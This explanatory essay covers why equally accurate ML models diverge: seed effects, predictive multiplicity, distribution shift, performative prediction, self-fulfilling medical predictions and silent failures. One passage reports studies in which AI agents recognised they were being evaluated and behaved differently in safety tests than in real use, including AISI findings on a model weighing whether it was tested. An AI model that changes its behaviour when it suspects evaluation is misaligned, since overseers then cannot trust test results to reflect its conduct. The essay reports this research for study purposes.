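The spread in accuracy between ResNet-50 models trained with different seeds was more than 20 times as large on pixelated images as on ordinary images. Held-out accuracy gave little indication of which models would perform best on corrupted images. But the effect of the seed varied a lot between tests, and it made little difference on images with altered brightness.

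### Genetic scores and medical models

Underspecification also occurs outside neural networks. A polygenic risk score predicts a trait by adding up small contributions from many genetic variants. Some variants occur together so often that researchers can't tell from the data which ones affect the trait. They therefore group such variants into clusters and use one variant from each.

D'Amour and colleagues used data from a mostly British group to build 1,000 scores for eye pressure, each with different representatives. The scores were about equally accurate on held-out British participants, but their accuracy varied far more on non-British participants. The rank correlation between accuracy in the two groups was only 0.135, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Choosing the best score for British participants would therefore barely help find a good one for non-British participants.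 A widely used method of choosing representatives did slightly better than random choice on the British participants and no better on the others.

The medical imaging evidence is more mixed. Ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease differed only in their random starting weights for fine-tuning. Their accuracy varied more on images from a new type of camera than on the standard test set, and the smaller number of new-camera images does not easily explain the difference (p = 0.007). Two of the versions estimated risk in nearly the same way on images from familiar cameras, but not on images from the new one.

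D'Amour and colleagues compared the accuracy of ten versions of a skin-condition classifier on each of four skin types. Accuracy varied more than expected from sampling noise for only one type (p = 0.03). Four independent tests would give at least one p-value that low by chance about 11% of the time, so this result is only suggestive, and D'Amour and colleagues call it exploratory.

A third medical model predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. Doctors usually order the relevant blood test routinely in the morning, and at other times mainly for patients who need closer monitoring. A model can therefore learn from both the time of a test and its result, but test schedules vary between hospitals. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 versions, with five seeds for each of three network designs. They then altered the times in the test records and removed blood tests that weren't directly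 relevant. For records from midnight to 6 a.m., the gap between the best and worst versions grew from 1.2 to 2.0 points on a 100-point measure of accuracy.

That is a small change in the average, but individual decisions differed more. When the records changed, two versions that differed only in their seeds each reversed some of their warnings, and the reversals were mostly for different patients or at different times in the two versions.

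### Equally accurate models that disagree about individuals

Models can disagree even without a stress test. If two models each correctly diagnose 90% of patients as ill or healthy, they might misdiagnose the same 10%, and so agree about every patient. If their errors have no patients in common, they disagree about 20%. Predictive multiplicity occurs when equally accurate models make different predictions for the same individual.

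In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) use a conflict ratio to measure how much comparable models disagree about a person. The ratio is the share of models that disagree with the majority. If 130 of 200 models would accept a job applicant and 70 would reject them, the ratio is 0.35. The maximum is 0.5. For a whole group, they report the share of people whose ratio exceeds some threshold. They argue that conflict ratios could help providers meet the EU AI Act's requirements to document accuracy for specific persons.

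In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 1,500 medical imaging models in groups of 50 that differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. In the main experiments, the share of images on which a group's models didn't all agree ranged from 1.2% for one design on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasound scans, so a patient's diagnosis could depend on the random seed.

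The higher figure needs some caution because an image counts even if only one model's prediction differs, and the breast ultrasound data contained only 546 training images. The models may also not have been equally good. With only 78 validation and 156 test images for breast ultrasound, one statistical test couldn't separate models whose accuracy differed by as much as 16 points. A second test, which compares models image by image, was stricter. Under that test, only 12% of the models of one design for abdominal CT scans were indistinguishable from the best one on the test set.

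Changing only the seed can also underestimate how much models disagree. Frohnapfel and colleagues created data in which half of the cases were coin flips, so independently trained models should split evenly on them. Ten thousand decision trees trained on the same 8,000 cases disagreed far too little. When each tree was trained on a different random resample of the cases, just 200 trees came close to the correct level of disagreement. On US census survey data, training on the same sample again produced less disagreement than training on new or resampled data.

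These figures include every model whose accuracy was within 10 percentage points of the best, so some of the conflict comes from models that a careful provider would reject. The coin-flip cases show that a high conflict ratio can also occur because the recorded features don't contain the answer, in which case better training can't settle it.

### Language models and learned instruments

D'Amour and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, from scratch with five seeds and fine-tuned each version 20 times to decide which person a pronoun refers to. All 100 models got between 96.0% and 96.5% of held-out cases right, but they relied to different degrees on gender stereotypes about occupations. The correlation between their preferences and the actual share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. This correlation had almost no relationship with accuracy, so a model didn't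 need the stereotypes to do the task well.

More recent work finds that the seed can change even the main score. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter language model to reason in Greek. Three runs that differed only in their seeds scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. This range of 7.7 points was larger than any measured effect of changing the data or the training method. Part of the difference was in following instructions. The weakest model omitted the requested answer line 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the others.

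With that spread, detecting a true improvement of 6.3 points would take about 11 training runs for each of the two methods. But three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. The estimated standard deviation is 4.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.3 to 27.7 points.

*Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports similar variation on some standard language tasks. Over five seeds, scores on the three least stable tasks had standard deviations of about 3.5 to 4.3 percentage points. No seed was consistently better than the others, not even 42, which some researchers believe is lucky.

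Seeds can also affect safety. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small language models on harmless questions and answers, then gave them 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, a model fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the requests across five seeds. Some of this variation came from randomness in generating the answers. Fine-tuning made the models substantially less safe with every seed, so a single run would have been enough to show that safety fell, but not to estimate reliably by how much.

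Some results hardly depend on the seed. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) compares two methods of training a model to write and correct programs, measured by the share of programs that pass their tests. For each method, the original run was within 0.15 percentage points of the average of two new runs, while the methods differed by 4.2 to 5.0 points. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) describes much the same large-scale internal structure in four small models with different seeds, although one part of it developed differently.

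*From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compares three seeds on 3,264 combinations of grammatical phenomenon and training configuration, and reports stable results in most cases. On a learning scale from 0 to 1, the median gap between the best and worst seed was 0.02, but in a tenth of cases it was at least 0.16.

In the Greek experiment, all three models reasoned in Greek, and their typical reasoning length varied only from 132 to 152 words. Their training examples contained Greek reasoning, so the data directly determined the language. This fits the idea that seeds matter most for behaviour that training doesn't determine. That idea is only a rough guide, though, because developers can't always tell in advance what the data will determine.

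Underspecification also affects models used as measuring instruments. Žliobaitė (2026), in *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, trained two models to infer air temperature from partly different sets of sensors. On data from a later period, the models were similar in average error, reliability of confidence estimates and resistance to noise. Yet the difference between their readings varied systematically with the true temperature. If a weather station replaced one model with the other, its records could show a change in temperature that never happened. Similarly, a film service that uses a learned model to estimate satisfaction could record a false change if it retrained the model between two surveys.

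### What changes when a system is retrained

Each time an adaptive system is retrained, the result may be a different model that scores equally well. Suppose a hospital retrains its model for diabetic eye disease each year, and the held-out score stays the same. The new version may still perform differently on images from an unfamiliar camera, and some patients may get a different diagnosis even though their eyes have not changed.

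If each update were an independent retraining with the same spread as in the ResNet-50 results, accuracy on pixelated images would change by more than 3.4 percentage points in about a third of updates. Held-out accuracy would change by more than 0.16 points equally often, so a developer who monitored only that score would see almost no sign of the larger changes on pixelated images.

Real updates may be less independent, since developers often start from the same pretrained model or continue training the current one. In the BERT experiments, models with the same pretraining tended to have similar gender correlations. But fine-tuning can still produce different models from one pretrained network, as it did in both the BiT and eye disease experiments. Fixing the seed makes a training run easier to repeat on the same data, but an adaptive system trains on new data each time, and new data can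 also change the resulting model.

D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a stress test result describes one trained model, not the procedure that produced it. To claim that a procedure reliably returns safe models, a developer has to retrain several times and test each resulting model. If ten retrained models all pass, a failure rate as high as 26% is still plausible, because a procedure with that rate would produce ten passes in a row 5% of the time. After 50 passes in a row, the highest plausible failure rate by the same standard is about 6%. These calculations assume that future training data resemble the present data, which may not be true if users or the system's own choices shift the data distribution.

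Few developers of large models can afford 50 training runs. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that comparisons across several random seeds are rare because fine-tuning large models is expensive. Testing only the current version is cheaper, and it is enough if the claim is only about that version.

### Ensembles, larger models and constraints

Averaging the predictions of many models in an ensemble makes the result depend less on any one seed and usually improves held-out accuracy, but it helps less when only some of the models have the desired behaviour. For example, averaging the peak forecasts for diseases A and B gives about 17%, which is wrong for both. In the image experiments, an ensemble of all 50 ResNet-50 models did worse on pixelated images than the best single model. A developer could find that model only by testing on pixelated images, so choosing a good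 model requires knowing what to test for.

Lockfisch and colleagues tested ensembles that make a prediction only when all their members agree and leave other cases to experts. In most of their experiments, these ensembles were more accurate on the cases they covered and agreed more often with one another than single models did. This seems a sensible way to use a medical model, provided the hospital has enough experts for the remaining cases. But it can't catch mistakes that every member makes, and all the models got some of the same chest X-rays wrong.

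Using a larger model sometimes increases agreement too. When Lockfisch and colleagues replaced a network of 5.3 million parameters with one of 19.5 million, accuracy rose by 4.4 points on both retinal scans and breast ultrasound. The share of images on which all 50 models agreed rose by 9.9 points for the retinal scans and 12.8 for the ultrasound. On the other three types of image, neither accuracy nor agreement changed much. The increase in agreement therefore seems to come from greater accuracy, which leaves fewer errors to disagree about, and not from size itself.

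Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared language models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. Early in training, models with different seeds became more alike, then rapidly diverged even as their predictions kept improving. Later, the larger models slowly became more similar again, but the smallest never did. Predictions remained less consistent across seeds for rare words and for nouns, verbs and adjectives than for common words and for grammatical words such as "the".

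These models are tiny by current standards, and the available evidence from larger models doesn't show the trend continuing until seeds hardly matter. The 35-billion-parameter model in the Greek experiment still varied by 7.7 points, and BiT varied more than ResNet-50 on images with altered contrast, despite being far more accurate.

Adding constraints, such as the infectious period in the epidemic example, addresses the cause more directly. D'Amour and colleagues argue that a constraint need not reduce held-out accuracy, because a model that satisfies it may already be among those that perform equally well. In a preliminary test, they removed the time of day from the kidney model's data, and the new model predicted held-out records as well as the original. The argument doesn't apply to structural failures. A skin cancer model that must ignore ink marks would lose a useful clue on the original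 test images, even if it did better in a clinic where no doctor had yet marked the lesion.

Constraints can enforce only requirements that somebody has thought of and found a way to express. Meeting one requirement may also be weak evidence of meeting the others. D'Amour and colleagues tested how well 100 BERT models judged whether one sentence follows from another, using stress tests that involved misspellings, negations, numbers and other complications. A model's accuracy on one kind of test was usually a poor guide to its accuracy on another.

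## Distribution shift, including shift the system causes

Data change while a system is in use, not only when researchers change them on purpose in a stress test. Viewers develop new tastes, hospitals buy new cameras, and sometimes the system itself causes the change. How much of a performance claim still holds depends on what has changed.

### Three kinds of shift

Let x stand for the features of a case and y for its outcome. The share of cases with a given x and y can be written in two ways:

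P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y)

A shift can therefore change the inputs P(x), the frequency of outcomes P(y), or the relation between them, P(y | x).

Covariate shift changes the distribution of inputs but not the relation between inputs and outcomes. Suppose a recommender predicts correctly on 90% of adults' visits and 60% of children's. If adults make 80% of the held-out visits, held-out accuracy is 84%. During the school holidays, children make half of the visits and accuracy falls to 75%, although the recommender is as good with each group as before. An analyst can reweight the two groups' held-out results to the new mix and get 75% without collecting new outcomes. This works only if the held-out data include every kind of visit that now occurs.

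Label shift changes how common each outcome is, but not what cases with a given outcome look like. Suppose a clinical model flags 80% of patients who have flu and 10% of those who don't. In winter, when 20% of patients have flu, the model's accuracy is 88%, and two thirds of the patients it flags have flu. In summer, when 2% have flu, accuracy rises to about 90%, but only 14% of flagged patients have it. The error rates among patients with flu and among those without it stay the same under label shift. However, a flag can become much weaker evidence of flu even when overall accuracy barely changes or improves.

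Concept shift changes the relation between inputs and outcomes. Suppose viewers like 70% of the comedies they see and 40% of the documentaries, and a year later these figures are reversed. Approval for a recommender that shows only comedies drops from 70% to 40%. A survey that showed people equal numbers of both would find 55% approval in both years, so the change would not show up in the inputs or the overall frequency of outcomes. Reweighting the old data can't help, because they describe a relation that no longer holds.

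Real shifts often combine these. A missing feature can also turn covariate shift into concept shift. If the service doesn't record whether children are watching, an increase in children's visits changes how viewers with the same recorded features respond.

### How well one score predicts another

When the data distribution shifts, model rankings tend to change less than scores, as happened on the rebuilt ImageNet test set. Rankings are less reliable when the models scored nearly the same before the shift, as with the genetic scores for eye pressure, or when they have different strengths, as with the two language models tested on easy and hard formatting questions.

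Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved as AI agents in a safety test and in similar situations from real use. The test examined whether agents respect warnings they come across during long tasks, and the real cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). People usually worry about the opposite, that a model behaves well only during tests.

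Even so, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) reports that, among six models, those with better scores on one such test tended to do better in real use. That supports using the test to compare models, but not to estimate how often a model will misbehave. Six models is a small sample, and Hsu and Arnesen could only approximately match the test cases to real ones.

The gap may come from what the models think the test is for. In their written reasoning, they mentioned being in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. They respected the warning in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly identified the test's aim, but in only 22.8% when they thought the aim was to resist malicious instructions planted in the task, perhaps because an agent that mistakes the warning for a planted instruction has a reason to ignore it. Hsu and Arnesen also tested experimentally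 whether these beliefs affect behaviour. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but naming the right or the wrong aim moved its success rate substantially in opposite directions.

A test can therefore itself be a shifted setting. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of episodes of one pre-release test, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

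### Performative prediction

In the film and flu examples, the data changed for reasons outside the system. But people also act on predictions, and their actions can change the outcomes. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of an epidemic forecast that prompts drastic public health measures. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) named this situation and developed a mathematical theory of it.

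The theory uses D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when a model with parameters θ is in use. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a cycle in which developers fit a model to the current data, and then deployment changes the data distribution to D(θ), for which the model is probably no longer the best. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that deployment can affect both the inputs and their relation to outcomes.

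*Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift* (2024) separates the model that shapes the data from the model under evaluation. Let R(θ, θ′) be the average penalty of model θ′ on the data that model θ produces. Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two properties that a deployed model θ can have:

- Performative stability: R(θ, θ) ≤ R(θ, θ′) for every θ′. No other model would do better on the data that θ produces, so retraining returns θ.
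- Performative optimality: R(θ, θ) ≤ R(θ′, θ′) for every θ′. No other model would do better on the data that it would itself produce.

Suppose a film service predicts what share of visitors will click on a film and displays that prediction next to it, and a higher displayed share attracts more clicks. If the displayed share is p, the actual share is 0.2 + 0.2p. Before the service displays anything, 20% of visitors click. When it displays 20%, 24% click, and when it updates the figure to 24%, 24.8% click. With repeated updates, the figure approaches 25%. At 25%, the forecast matches the actual share and retraining no longer changes it, so the forecast is stable.

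The stable forecast isn't optimal, though. If the penalty is the squared difference between the forecast p and what each visitor does (1 for a click, 0 for none), the average penalty is 0.2 − 0.2p + 0.6p². This equals 0.1875 at the stable forecast but only 0.1833 when the service displays 16.7%. That forecast is too low, since 23.3% of visitors then click. But visitors' behaviour is easier to predict when fewer of them click, and this reduces the average penalty by more than the error adds. "Optimal" here refers only to the accuracy of the predictions, not to whether visitors enjoy the film.

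According to *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024), a stable model appears optimal on the data that results from its use, but its penalty is never lower than that of a performatively optimal model. Developers who retrain a system and get the same model back have therefore shown only that it is stable. The film server that kept offering categories 0 to 19 to a user who liked only category 90 had reached a similarly stable state, since its estimates for the films it showed matched its log.

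Repeated retraining doesn't always reach a stable forecast. Suppose a navigation app forecasts the travel time on a road, and drivers avoid the road when the forecast is long. If the forecast is f minutes, the trip takes 50 − 1.5f minutes, so a forecast of 20 is stable. If the app starts at 22 and then always forecasts the last trip time, the first three trips take 17, 24.5 and 13.25 minutes. The forecasts alternate above and below 20, moving further from it with each update. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* calls this kind of repeated updating a cat-and-mouse game.

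Smaller updates solve the problem here. If the app moves its forecast only a fifth of the way towards the latest measured time, the forecast goes from 22 to 21 to 20.5 and settles at 20. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* proves a much more general result for learners that update as data arrive. If, in the long run, a learner's average penalty is no higher than that of the best single model in hindsight, the learner converges to stability no matter how deployment affects the data. This guarantees only stability, which may be far from the best outcome for the people involved.

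### Self-fulfilling predictions in medicine

A prediction can cause harm and still turn out to be accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) studies models that predict a patient's outcome, such as the chance of surviving six months. Hospitals often set a threshold and treat only the patients whose predicted chance is above it.

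In their hypothetical example, a medical centre gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. Because the therapy has side effects, experts advise the centre to use it less. The centre reserves it for patients with the longest expected survival, which it predicts from how fast the tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer receive the therapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. The centre now withholds treatment from the patients who would benefit and continues to treat those who don't.

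The centre then checks how well the model distinguishes survivors from other patients. The usual measure is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive case, here a survivor, has a higher prediction than a randomly chosen negative case, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 is perfect. Label shift alone leaves the AUC unchanged, because the AUC compares cases with different outcomes regardless of how common each outcome is.

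Van Amsterdam and colleagues show in their proof that if a model gives only two different predictions, its AUC is the average of the share of survivors who are in the group with the higher prediction and the share of deaths that occur in the group with the lower prediction. Suppose the two groups are the same size, and their survival rates are 60% and 40% when everyone gets radiotherapy. Without radiotherapy, survival in the second group falls to 20%.

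| | Centre treats everyone | Centre follows the model |
|---|---|---|
| Survival, slow-growing tumours | 60% | 60% |
| Survival, fast-growing tumours | 40% | 20% |
| Average survival | 50% | 40% |
| Share of survivors with slow-growing tumours | 60% | 75% |
| Share of deaths with fast-growing tumours | 60% | 67% |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Out of every 200 patients, 20 more die than before. The AUC rises because withholding treatment widens the difference between the groups. A centre that monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model worked better in use than in validation.

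### When a rising AUC means harm

Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment, and harmful if it makes the outcome worse for some group of patients. They analyse a simple case with two groups of patients in fixed proportions. Before deployment, doctors treat either everyone or no one. Afterwards, they treat only the group with the higher predicted probability of the outcome. The outcome may be good, such as survival, or bad, such as a heart attack.

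Under these assumptions, treatment changes for only one group. The AUC rises if that group's outcomes move away from the other group's and falls if they move closer. Someone who knows the earlier policy, whether the predicted outcome is good or bad, and whether the AUC rose or fell can therefore infer whether the change helped or harmed patients.

| Predicted outcome | Earlier policy | If the AUC rises, deployment was | If the AUC falls, deployment was |
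|---|---|---|---|
| Good, such as survival | Treat everyone | harmful | beneficial |
| Good, such as survival | Treat no one | beneficial | harmful |
| Bad, such as a heart attack | Treat everyone | beneficial | harmful |
| Bad, such as a heart attack | Treat no one | harmful | beneficial |

The radiotherapy example belongs in the top row. For the bottom row, suppose two groups of equal size have heart attack risks of 30% and 10%. The hospital starts giving the high-risk group a preventive drug, which halves that group's risk to 15%. The average risk falls from 20% to 12.5%, but the model's AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.56 because the two groups' risks are closer together. A hospital that required a stable AUC might withdraw a model that was helping to prevent heart attacks.

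Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that when the predicted outcome is good and the treatment never makes it less likely in either group, the model is always self-fulfilling, whatever its AUC on the historical data. An accurate model does not guarantee a beneficial policy, even if it stays accurate at other hospitals, because the benefit depends on how treatment affects the patients whose care changes.

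Van Amsterdam and colleagues varied the size of the treatment effect and how much it differed between groups to see how extreme the circumstances must be for harmful self-fulfilling models to appear. Such models appeared even with moderate treatment effects, and the AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1. These were calculations without patient data, so they don't show how often hospitals use such models. However, using predictions to withhold treatment is an existing practice. The paper cites scores for small cell lung cancer, such as the Manchester score, that aim to spare patients with a poor prognosis from treatment expected to be futile.

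The table depends on the simplifying assumptions. If the mix of patients changes at the same time, or doctors already treated some patients and not others, the AUC can rise or fall for other reasons. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend the table only for judging whether past deployments may have done harm, not for evaluating new models.

### Calibration before and after deployment

A model is calibrated if, among patients with a predicted 40% chance of survival, 40% survive, and likewise for every other prediction it makes. The radiotherapy model was calibrated when the centre treated everyone. Once the centre followed it, only 20% of the patients given a 40% chance of survival lived. This loss of calibration did not show in the AUC, which depends only on the order of the predictions and not on their values.

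One might therefore want a model that stays calibrated after deployment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that such a model has made no difference to the outcome it predicts. For each group,

change in survival = (change in the share who get treatment) × (effect of treatment on survival)

If the predictions were right before deployment and are still right afterwards, survival has not changed in either group. So for each group, either the treatment is the same as before or it doesn't affect survival.

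Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that a model calibrated at both times is not useful for treatment decisions. This is too strong if treatment has drawbacks that the predicted outcome doesn't include. If the centre had withdrawn radiotherapy only from patients with slow-growing tumours, survival would have stayed the same and the model would have stayed calibrated, but those patients would have avoided the side effects, which was the purpose of the change.

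Losing calibration isn't necessarily bad either. The heart attack model loses it because the drug works, and patients with a predicted risk of 30% now have a risk of 15%. A change in calibration shows that the patients or their care have changed, but finding out whether the change was an improvement requires data on outcomes and treatment.

### When adaptation helps

Defenders of adaptive systems can reply that these systems are designed to handle shift by retraining when the data change. In medicine, many experts recommend monitoring models and updating them when performance drops. Monitoring and updating are often the right remedy for shift that the system does not cause, provided the system observes the outcomes it needs.

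A greedy recommender that averages over its whole history can fail to adapt to the reversal of tastes in comedies and documentaries. It starts with estimates of 70% for comedies and 40% for documentaries. After the reversal, it keeps showing comedies, and their average sinks towards 40% but stays above it. The estimate for documentaries stays at 40% because the service no longer shows any. The recommender will therefore probably keep choosing comedies indefinitely, even though it updates after every visit.

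If the service used ε-greedy exploration at 10% and averaged over only the latest 1,000 showings, about 50 of those would be documentaries, and viewers would like about 35 of them. The recommender would soon switch to documentaries. It would adapt successfully because it keeps trying the alternative and discards old data.

Retraining also works well when a system has little effect on its own data. *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift* points out that the stable and optimal models are then close, so developers don't need to model the effect explicitly. In the popularity example, the stable forecast was 25% and the optimal one 16.7%. If the displayed figure had a tenth of the influence, the forecasts would be 20.4% and 19.8%.

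### When adaptation feeds the loop

In the radiotherapy example, retraining hides the error. The new data show survival of 60% for slow-growing tumours and 20% for fast-growing ones, so the next version predicts those rates. It is calibrated, its AUC is 0.71, and retraining it again returns the same model. The predicted 20% also looks like a stronger reason to withhold treatment than the original 40% did. Since patients with fast-growing tumours no longer get radiotherapy, the new data contain no evidence that it would double their chance of survival.

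The loop can also hide later improvements in treatment. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* considers a hypothetical rule for ECMO, in which a machine oxygenates the patient's blood outside the body. The rule excludes patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%, including some who have had stem-cell transplants. Excluding these patients may lower their survival, which appears to confirm the rule. If ECMO technology later improves enough to save such patients, the hospital will have no treated cases to learn this from.

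*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes self-fulfilling predictions that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about. Suppose doctors withdraw treatment because of a prediction that the patient will die, and the patient would have died even with treatment. The prediction did no harm, but the death gives no evidence about whether treatment could have worked.

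*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. This weakens the loop but leaves the model with less data. The article also proposes learning from patients whom doctors treated despite a poor prediction. Suppose doctors overrule the radiotherapy model for a tenth of the patients with fast-growing tumours, and 40% of those treated survive. Survival across the whole group is then 22%, so a model that considers only tumour growth barely changes its prediction. A model that also records treatment can distinguish the 40% survival rate of treated patients from the 20% rate of untreated ones.

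Even that comparison can mislead if doctors make exceptions mainly for stronger patients, because those patients might have lived longer anyway. As in the casino, an unrecorded factor then affects both the choice and the result. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend models that predict how each patient would fare with and without treatment. Developers can train these on large randomised trials, or on ordinary records if those plausibly include every such factor.

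To find out whether using a model helps patients, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomised trial, which gives the model to some randomly chosen caregivers and not to others. Other changes in care over the same period could distort a comparison of outcomes before and after deployment. In the radiotherapy example, a large trial would find average survival of about 40% among patients whose caregivers used the model and 50% among the rest.

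## Failures that go unseen because outcomes are missing

A trial can reveal the harm in the radiotherapy example because the centre eventually learns which patients survived. Operators of many deployed systems have no such data, so their models can fail silently. In a silent failure, the model performs poorly on the target outcome but none of the system's own metrics or alarms shows it.

### How outcomes go missing

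Some outcomes arrive late. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) points out that a bank may confirm fraud only after an investigation or a customer's report, and that a borrower may default months after getting a loan. In one of the paper's examples, a music service learns only after 37 days whether a subscriber has failed to renew. If that service retrained its model every week, it would train five newer versions before the first results for any given version came in.

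Other outcomes exist only for some decisions. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels. Suppose a lender's model approves 600 of 1,000 applicants and 570 of them repay, so 95% of its approvals were right. The 400 rejected applicants never repay or default because they get no loan. If 360 of them would have defaulted, the model was right for 93% of all applicants, but if only 40 would have, it was right for 61%. The lender's records and the data for the next version of the model are the same in both cases.

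Many outcomes are never recorded. The film service doesn't measure satisfaction, and dissatisfied subscribers may cancel without giving a reason. Suppose 700 of 1,000 subscribers like 80% of what they watch and the other 300 like 20%, for an average of 62%. If 200 of the unhappy subscribers leave, a survey of the remaining 800 gives an average of 72.5%, so satisfaction seems to have risen even though nobody likes the films more than before.

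### Why inputs alone are not enough

An operator without outcomes still has the model's inputs and outputs, and usually some old data with known outcomes. Suppose the music service's model predicts that active listeners will stay and inactive ones will leave. Last year 12.5% of subscribers were inactive, and the model was right about 90% of each group. This month the records show 500 of 1,000 subscribers as inactive. There are two possible explanations:

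- People really are listening less. The inactive subscribers behave like last year's, and 90% of them will leave.
- A step that matches subscribers to their listening history has failed, and the records show no activity for 375 people who listen as much as ever. Only 10% of these will leave, along with 90% of the 125 who are really inactive.

| | Listening fell | Records failed |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded as active, predicted to stay | 500 | 500 |
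| Recorded as inactive, predicted to leave | 500 | 500 |
| Correct predictions among the "active" | 450 | 450 |
| Correct predictions among the "inactive" | 450 | 150 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 60% |

Any estimate based on the inputs, the outputs and last year's data must be the same in both cases, so in one of them it is wrong by at least 15 percentage points. Having a million subscribers instead of a thousand wouldn't lower that minimum error.

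*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that an arbitrary model's accuracy on new data can be estimated only under assumptions that, together with the old labelled data and the new inputs, leave a single possible relation between new inputs and outcomes, so no method works for every kind of shift. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) gives an example in which two rules, one based on a point's horizontal position and the other on its vertical position, fit all the old labelled data and all the new unlabelled points. According to *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026), more unlabelled inputs give a more precise picture of the inputs but can't show which labelling is true. Guarantees become possible if we assume a link between the old and new data, such as covariate shift or label shift.

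The choice between those two assumptions can change the estimated accuracy. The flu model described earlier flags 80% of patients with flu and 10% of the others, so in winter, when 20% of patients have flu, it flags 24% of them. Suppose it starts flagging 66%. Under label shift, 80% of patients now have flu and the model's accuracy is 82%. Under covariate shift with the flag as the only input, flagged and unflagged patients are each as likely to have flu as before, so 46% of patients have flu and accuracy is 76%. We can't determine from the flags alone which assumption holds.

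Methods that estimate performance without new outcomes differ mainly in what they assume. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) lists several earlier ones. One assumed covariate shift and needed users to specify which features had shifted, another assumed that the frequency of each outcome was known, and another assumed that features were independent in a certain way given the outcome.

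### Reweighting old data

Reweighting assumes covariate shift. Each old case with features x gets the weight

w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x)

and the estimate is the model's weighted average score on the old cases. In the music example, inactive subscribers went from 12.5% to 50% of the total, so each old inactive case gets a weight of 4, and each active case 0.57. The estimated accuracy is 90%, which is correct if listening really fell. If the records failed, it is 30 points too high, because "inactive" no longer means what it did last year.

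Leest and colleagues tested this on real data from a music service. They simulated a change in behaviour by oversampling less active users. They also simulated a failed join, the kind of matching error described above, by setting activity to zero for a random half of the records. They compared reweighting with optimal transport, which pairs new records with old labelled ones, assuming that only the recorded values have changed, not the outcomes. The table gives the average error of each method's estimate of F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of predicted leavers who leave with the share of actual leavers the model finds.

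| What changed | Assume no change | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Records (failed join) | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well when its assumption held and did worse than assuming no change when it didn't. When both changes happened together, neither method was useful.

### Counterfactual model testing

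Leest and colleagues propose using records that the data pipeline already keeps, such as a log of failed joins, to separate the two kinds of change. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Identify the fault and measure how often it occurs in the current data.
2. Reproduce it in old labelled data, by erasing the same fields at the same rate and filling the gaps as the live system does.
3. Reweight the old cases to match the current population, using only features that the fault didn't affect.
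4. Run the model on the altered cases and score it against their known outcomes.

In the music example, suppose the log shows that the join failed for three in seven subscribers, which distinguishes the two explanations. Erasing the listening history of that share of last year's subscribers produces the same 500 "inactive" records per thousand that the service now has, and the model's accuracy on them is 60%.

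The experiments used twelve benchmark datasets with different populations, plus data on subscriptions, trip durations and loans. Leest and colleagues added faults of six types, including missing values, stale data and changed units, and knew the true outcomes. For missing values, the average errors in estimated accuracy, in percentage points, were as follows:

| Method | Twelve benchmarks | Subscriptions | Loans |
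|---|---|---|---|
| Assume no change | 3.38 | 13.45 | 6.71 |
| Reweighting | 2.55 | 4.87 | 1.80 |
| Optimal transport | 5.79 | 6.27 | 1.61 |
| Counterfactual testing | 1.70 | 2.95 | 1.46 |

The advantage held for most other faults and measures. For F1 on the loan data with missing values, however, assuming no change gave the smallest error.

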